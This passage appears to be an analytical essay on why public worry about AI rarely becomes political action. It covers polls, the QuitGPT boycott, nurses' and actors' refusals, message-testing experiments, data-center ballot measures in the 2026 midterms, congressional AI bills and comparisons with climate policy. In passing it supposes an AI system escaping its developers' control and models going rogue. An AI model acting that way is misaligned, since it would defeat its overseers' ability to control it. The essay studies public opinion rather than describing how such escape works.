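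The collective action account fits AI at least as well as it fits trucks. Someone who cancels a $20 monthly subscription withholds $240 a year from a very large industry, and someone who stops using a free version withholds almost nothing. One person's AI use also contributes less directly to harm than driving does. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, but whether a copywriter loses their job depends mainly on what employers and AI companies do, and hardly at all on whether one other person uses a chatbot.

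Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, accepts that each person has only a modest effect, but argues that the public as a whole could have an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. He wants readers to act together. But if one person's effect is modest, someone worried about AI has little reason to stop using it unless others do too.

Present bias is a better explanation than free riding for why people put up with harm to themselves. Someone who fears losing the ability to think without a chatbot would get most of the benefit of cutting back, so free riding can't explain why they don't. Present bias also fits chatbots better than cars, because a chatbot helps within seconds while any loss of skill builds up over months.

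Suppose a chatbot would save a student two hours on an essay today but add two and a half hours of study later in the course. If the student is as present-biased as the car buyer in the earlier example (a β of 0.7), the later hours count as only 1.75, so the student uses the chatbot. A week earlier, the same student would have planned to write the essay unaided. Many of the users who told pollsters they take easy shortcuts may be in this position. But feeling lazy isn't proof of harm, and most people in the Elon survey also said good things about AI, such as that it had helped them learn.

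Some people use AI because they are under pressure at work. According to the digest from The Contentious Politics of AI Network, Accenture told staff that they needed to embrace AI to have a chance of promotion, and PwC threatened to get rid of those who wouldn't. The digest also describes research, based on two surveys of over 1,000 employees, in which those who used AI more were both more anxious about its effects and more inclined to resist it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if use were a sign of approval. (Heavy users may also have the jobs that AI threatens most, which would make them anxious in any case.)

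Employers can't be the main reason for all this use, however. Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults without a job used AI weekly. About 60% of American adults work, so the overall figure of 65% implies that roughly 76% of workers did. If workers would otherwise have used AI at the same rate as adults without jobs, having a job would account for about 16 of those 65 percentage points. That is probably too high, since many people without jobs are retired and would use AI less anyway. The 16 points also include workers who use AI willingly.

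Pressure from rivals is harder to measure. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot, or a freelancer whose competitors do, can feel pushed to use one even if no one tells them to, much as drivers can feel pushed to buy a larger vehicle when others have one.

People therefore seem to use AI day to day mostly because it is useful, and partly because of pressure at work. Worry about society does little to discourage them because one person's abstaining has little effect. They can keep using AI and still be sincere when they tell pollsters that they are worried.

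### Whether users want AI left alone

Most people who use AI also want the government to prioritise human control of it, which suggests that using AI is not a sign of confidence in it. About 80% of adults want human control to be a priority, and 77% use AI. Even if all the non-users (23% of adults) were part of that 80%, the other 57% would have to be users, so at least 74% of users want human control to be a priority. With Pew's narrower count of chatbot users, the minimum is 59%.

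These calculations are rough because they combine polls from different months. We can also conclude less from them about users' views on the pace of development. The minimum share of users who think AI is moving too fast is 53% with Navigator's count of users, but only 27% with Pew's. Wanting human control to be a priority is also much vaguer than supporting a particular law.

Users may still be somewhat less worried than non-users. GovAI's evidence review *What does the public think about AI?* finds that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses.

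Some enthusiastic AI users are also politically active. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes one such group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", identified in a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They use AI avidly and are more willing than average to trust it with their finances or with mentoring their children. They are also acutely worried about its risks, and take part in protests and other civic action much more often than their fellow citizens.

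The researchers divided the public into 20 groups and selected five for their readiness to act and their concern about AI or exposure to it at work. The Tech-Positive Urbanites were one of these five, so we can't use them to judge whether AI users in general are more active than non-users. They do show that a person can use AI heavily, worry about it and be politically engaged.

### Quitting, boycotting and refusing

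Many people who don't use AI may simply have no use for it, so non-use alone doesn't show that they are avoiding it on principle. In the Elon survey, 16% of Americans expected that AI would never affect them significantly. A better sign of avoidance is using AI for some purposes but not others. In the AP-NORC poll, only 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue in the midterm elections, and only 10% to decide whom to vote for. Some of the rest presumably don't trust AI with politics, although others would not have looked up the candidates at all.

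The best-known boycott is QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026 and urged people to stop using ChatGPT. Its organisers objected to donations to Donald Trump, so people could join without being worried about AI itself. They could also switch to another company's chatbot and use AI as much as before. Like the fall in Tesla registrations after Elon Musk bought Twitter, such a boycott may reflect people's opinion of a company more than their view of the technology.

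Workers have had more success by refusing together. About 15,000 nurses in New York went on strike in January and February 2026, partly over AI, and won contract protections against it for the first time, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity voted by 99% to refuse digital scanning on set because they feared companies would use the scans for AI.

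The collective action account predicts this. An actor who refuses a scan alone may lose the part to someone who accepts, but if everyone refuses, the studio has no one else to cast. Only the nurses had made a sacrifice, since the actors had voted to refuse but had not yet done so. Both groups also had a union and a specific demand to make of an employer, which most people who worry about AI do not have.

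### Which harms make people willing to act

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn the public about human extinction or about harms that people can already see. Some worry that warnings about extinction might distract from present problems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

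According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, warnings about extinction made people more afraid of it but no less worried about present harms. Participants remained more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about extinction, whatever they read. This is more evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, though the experiments measured concern, not action.

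Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to measuring action. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, to find out which would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes, which were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages, and picked the most and the least compelling in each set. The simplest way to score such a test is

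score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences in scores.

But the method can't show how many people would act. Every set has a winner and a loser, so the scores must average about zero, and the ranking could be the same whether every message would get half the country to protest or none would persuade anybody. Respondents also didn't have to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

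Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can also change the result. Mental health would have scored about average without a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. It then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms came top of its index with a score of 100, followed by job losses at 58 and harm to relationships at 38. Human extinction came last with 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm against the most motivating one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would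 act.

Extinction ranked last in both studies, even though they used different methods in different countries. Jobs ranked first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. The American study didn't include environmental messages, so we can't tell whether jobs would still have ranked first if it had.

These rankings are compatible with widespread concern about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about it, and the AP-NORC poll found even wider support for keeping AI under human control. People may take a danger seriously and still find a message about their job or their children more compelling. The results also don't suggest that only sudden disasters can move people, because lost jobs and weaker relationships are slow-moving AI risks.

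People may worry most about one harm from AI but be more willing to act on another. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network concluded that such weapons were therefore the most likely to provoke protests. But environmental harms came top when the researchers asked about willingness to act.

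The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were more willing when they thought a harm was already arriving or when they were concerned for others. This doesn't show that making people angry would make them act, since those who are already politically active may get angry more easily. Making a harm feel closer may not lead people to act either, because most attempts to do this with climate change have not led them to do more about it.

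Both teams want their findings to help campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues argue openly for mobilising the public, and Social Change Lab sought money for its experiments by promising evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Both teams therefore have a reason to find that some message works, but no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly, since many of the campaigners they hope to help care most about extinction.

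The trial recorded one action, signing a genuine petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter of the participants, at least 860 people, had signed by the end. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing takes very little effort, and these people had just spent time reading about what AI might do. A much smaller share would presumably have looked for the petition themselves.

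## Whether worry about AI turns into political pressure

A slow-moving AI risk is harm from AI that builds up over years without any single disaster. Job loss is the most familiar example. A company that adopts AI may stop replacing people who leave instead of laying anyone off, so some of the people harmed are applicants who never learn why they weren't hired.

Another example is the gradual loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, the dependence weakens, and strikes, spending and even votes may count for less. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each employer or ministry could be making a sensible decision, and people might not notice how much influence they had lost until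 they had too little left to recover it.

With slow-moving AI risks, as with most climate change, there is never an obvious day on which to act. In a sudden catastrophe, by contrast, an AI system might escape its developers' control or help someone release a pathogen, and the harm could be obvious within days.

### How high AI ranks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but politicians can't infer from that whether anyone will vote on the issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

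Voters can care about AI without ranking it in their top two issues, so "don't care" goes too far. But the figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these percentages imprecise, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had very little effect on how voters ranked it.

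Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Voters may also see little difference between the candidates. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

AI appears far more important in another survey. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). This survey covered different countries and also asked a different question. Asking about the next five years leads people to think about the future, while people asked about top issues tend to think of current expenses. The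 results also depend on how many issues people can choose. If everyone picked at random from a list of 15, each issue would be chosen by 13% of people with two picks each and 33% with five.

Polls around the US midterm elections of November 2026 varied even more. Most asked about data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. The figures below come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Jain, GZERO Media, Lundry, 2026) and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

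| Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| Public First, 15 countries | AI development is a top concern for the next five years | Just over a third |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| The Argument | AI is one of their two top issues | 6% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
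| Cygnal | AI is what drove their vote | 1% |

An experiment by TrueDot shows how much of this can come from wording alone. The firm randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters and asked one half how far the candidates' views on data centers had affected their choice; 57% answered "some" or "a lot". It first asked the other half whether those views had affected their choice at all, and only 33% said they had. Lundry's explanation is that people asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered somewhat. OpenAI, which paid for the poll, would presumably like voters to care less about data centers, but that can't explain a 24-point difference between two random halves of the same sample.

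A small number of voters can still matter in a close race. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so if 3% switched because of data centers, the margin could move by six points. But many voters who name data centers as their most important issue would have supported the same candidate anyway.

### An experiment with real petitions

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether political messages about AI make people act. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a short statement about automation and AI attributed to a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing.

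The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

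In the control group, two thirds of people already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these answers as follows, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

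Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI changes what policies people want but makes them less willing to mobilise. The table supports this for only two of the three statements. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what a worried campaigner would say, produced the largest rise in demand for government action but made people neither more nor less willing to sign. The lack of any increase in signing should worry campaigners more than the small declines the other two statements produced.

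Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. This is a much bigger shortfall than in most experiments on hypothetical bias. Some of it is probably due to inconvenience, because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on intentions, not on signing.

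In Social Change Lab's British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation. The reason for the different result is unclear because the two studies differ in so many ways. The British participants had read about specific harms and answered in 2026, when AI was much more capable and received much more news coverage.

Among those who did sign in the 2024 experiment, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues think this moderation helps explain why parties had said so little about AI, because parties look for issues that divide people and the statements in the experiment tended to weaken existing views. When the researchers followed up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no lasting change in policy preferences. However, one statement from an invented politician is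 a poor substitute for a real campaign, and two years later American candidates were campaigning against part of the AI industry.

### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, by Lundry's count. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Mills gives a narrower count of 40 out of 41. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, voted by about 80% to overturn four rezonings for a data center, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

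Many of the measures arose from local disputes, so these places were not a random sample of the country, and their voters were well under 1% of those who voted that day. But opposition was national, with 76% of voters in both the CBS and NBC exit polls against a data center in their own community. In the CBS poll, 62% of Republicans were opposed.

Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reported that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points.

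It is harder to show that the issue won these races, because Democrats did well across the country and took control of Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centers mattered, but concedes that Democrats who featured them in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to advertise on the issue.

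CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a clearer sign of low salience. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Battleground voters in an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power favored Democrats on the issue by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But that advantage only changes results if people vote on the issue, and in NBC's poll far more voters cited corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) as a crucial or major factor.

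AI-related election spending was also largely inconclusive. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million of AI-related money into 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Public First (unrelated to the research firm of the same name) has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Marc Andreessen says that people's use of AI reveals more than their answers to pollsters, but he gave Leading the Future $25 million, which suggests he thinks voters' opinions are worth trying to influence.

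The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In a Democratic primary in New York, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to another candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Molly White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won all their safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Most of those losers seem to have been Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so the results are poor evidence that voters were punishing the AI industry.

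### Why data centers moved people

Data centers are a visible, local harm, and people object to them more the closer they are to home. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, they split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in their state and 65% opposed them in their own town.

The wording of the ballot measures had a similar effect. The restrictive side averaged 79% of the vote on measures about a specific project, but only 51% on measures about procedure that never mentioned data centers. It lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, on a proposal to require an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

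The collective action account predicts much of this, because a town that blocks a data center keeps much of the benefit, such as less noise and a preserved landscape. A single vote also counts for more in a town. Zoning rules were the only way Sprigg Township, Ohio, could get a say over a proposed data center, and voters adopted them by a margin of about 40 votes. But the company can build in the next town, so these victories may do little to slow AI unless so many places refuse that building becomes much more expensive.

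Many of these voters weren't trying to slow AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills and 15% said harm from AI. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), supporters of Trump's MAGA movement said by about two to one that companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, rather than pause. Yet 40% of them opposed a data center within ten miles of their home, while 29% supported one.

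Concern for the environment also played a part. The share of Americans who are extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Opposition to data centers shows that people will act politically against the AI industry when the harm is local. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would act against a gradual loss of influence, which isn't tied to a particular place.

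### What Congress is considering

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Of these three bills, the revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

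As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three are aimed mainly at dangerous models, and none deals directly with job losses. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities could still slow both kinds of harm by giving workers and governments more time to adjust.

Public worry probably helped these bills advance, but so did organised groups and alarming events. In a letter dated 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding standards. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. Low salience can give such groups room to influence legislators, as it did when Washington's legislature passed its carbon market.

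None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump opposes slowing AI development and can veto what they pass.

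### How well the climate comparison holds up

Whether AI will follow the same path as climate change depends on which AI risk is meant.

| | Climate change | Sudden AI catastrophe | Slow-moving AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | Billions of emitters | A few developers and governments | Developers, employers and users |
| Speed | Decades | Possibly days | Years |
| Visibility of harm | Measurable, and often visible | Little before the event | Job losses are visible, but their cause is disputed |
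| Private benefit | Transport, heat and comfort | Profit and new discoveries | Time and money saved every day |
| Organised opposition | Fossil-fuel companies and others | Part of the AI industry | Part of the AI industry, and perhaps employers |
| Party divide in the US | Very wide | Narrower so far | Narrower so far |

The small number of AI developers is the best reason to expect AI to be easier. A climate campaigner makes this point in *Notes from the other existential risk*, which compares billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two important governments. It applies best to sudden catastrophe. A few companies build the most advanced models, but millions of employers decide whether to replace people with them. The number of companies able to build dangerous models may also grow. (The climate contrast is a little overstated too, because a rule on fuel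 economy binds only a couple of dozen carmakers.)

AI is changing faster than the climate, which leaves less time to legislate. But because of that speed, many of today's voters expect to live with the results, so people's tendency to discount the distant future should matter less for AI than it does for climate change.

Climate policy has an advantage over AI policy because warming is easier to observe. Scientists can measure it to a fraction of a degree, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much influence people lose to AI. Even a lost job is hard to attribute to AI, since an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or blame the economy for cuts it made because of AI.

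The benefits of AI make restraint harder to argue for. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, as some people claim AI will. But a rule on future models would let today's users keep the chatbots they have, whereas a fuel tax raises a price that drivers see every week. In this respect AI rules look more like Switzerland's 2023 climate law, which passed, than its 2021 law, which didn't. Opponents of such a rule would have to persuade people to care about losing discoveries that haven't been made yet.

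Organised opposition is strong in both cases, but AI companies are more divided than oil companies. Public First has outspent Leading the Future in at least one important race, whereas oil companies rarely fund campaigns for stricter climate rules. Spending on AI campaigns could also grow. The $79 million comes to about $1.2 million per seat, while opponents of Washington State's carbon fee spent $31.6 million on a single ballot measure.

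Partisan division may be the most important difference between climate change and AI, but that difference might not last. In the late 1990s, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun. Opinion on AI could also come to divide along party lines. The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bill from two Republicans with a Democratic cosponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its lead Republican was not formally on the revised version, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three December bills with any Republican backer. But Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House energy and commerce committee, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

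### Learning from climate policy

In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Steve Newman argued that AI campaigners should copy climate campaigners. Climate change looked hopeless in the 1970s, when solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they do now, but decades of steady work made it manageable. Newman wants AI campaigners to be similarly patient. They should get to know politicians, describe the problem as solvable, win small victories early and build organisations that know how to write policy.

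His best example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history. He argues that it was possible because campaigners had kept attention on the issue for decades and organisations had detailed policies ready when Congress wanted them. If he is right, public worry can be useful even when it rarely changes what people buy.

The example has looked weaker since 2025, when Congress ended or cut back many of the law's tax credits, including the one for electric cars. Preparation helped to pass the law but couldn't protect it from a change of government. Newman acknowledges that AI differs in ways that make patience risky. AI may advance much faster. Clean energy also eventually became cheap enough to compete on price, and he doubts that will happen with safe AI. But he expects AI safety measures to cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system.

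### Do voters have any reason to get AI right?

A more pessimistic argument is that voters have little reason to form accurate views about AI. Bryan Caplan made the general case in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). A shopper who is wrong about a product loses money, but a voter who is wrong about a policy almost never changes the result. People can therefore believe whatever feels good or suits their political side, with almost no personal consequences. The same reasoning extends to an engineer at an AI company, whose work may add only slightly to the danger but pays very well.

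Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. If one candidate in a similar election would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by a tenth of a percentage point, voting for that candidate would improve the voter's own chance of survival by about 1 in 60 billion, which is too little to justify an evening of reading about the candidates. But with 8.2 billion people alive, the same vote would save about a seventh of a life on average. As with a ban on pickups, a voter who cares even slightly about strangers has a reason to find out which candidate would reduce the risk.

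Caplan's argument fits how little people know about AI. Battiston and colleagues offered a small payment for correct answers, but only 24% of people correctly said that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, which is worse than random guessing among the three options. But poorly informed people can be too worried as easily as too relaxed, and most of the public is worried. The argument better explains why that worry is vague than why it has so little effect.

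### Whether people need an alarm

Many people who work on AI safety think the public will act only after a shock. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk, argued in 2017 that the shock may never come, because there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence. He relied on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who filled a room with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People don't want to look panicky, so each person sees the others staying calm. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave, and that nothing will do this for AI.

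Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes people slow to react to a danger but doubts that they need an alarm before they act. Fire alarms don't reliably get people moving. In a rerun of the experiment with an alarm ringing, people still sat in the smoke beside the actors. She argues that people more often respond eventually, as evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to speak.

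Events since then have mostly supported her. Worry about AI became widespread without any single event that settled the argument, and data centers went from a minor issue to a national one in about a year. The incidents of summer 2026 probably sped up the bills in Congress, but shocks don't always lead to action. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan, neither of which led to changes in proportion to the problem. It draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement and ready-to-use ideas at the same time. The campaigner argues that AI policy has plenty of ideas but doesn't yet have a broad movement.

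Grace admits it isn't obvious that this gradual process will be enough. The share of Americans who worry a great deal about global warming took years to rise by about ten percentage points, and the country still has no national carbon price.
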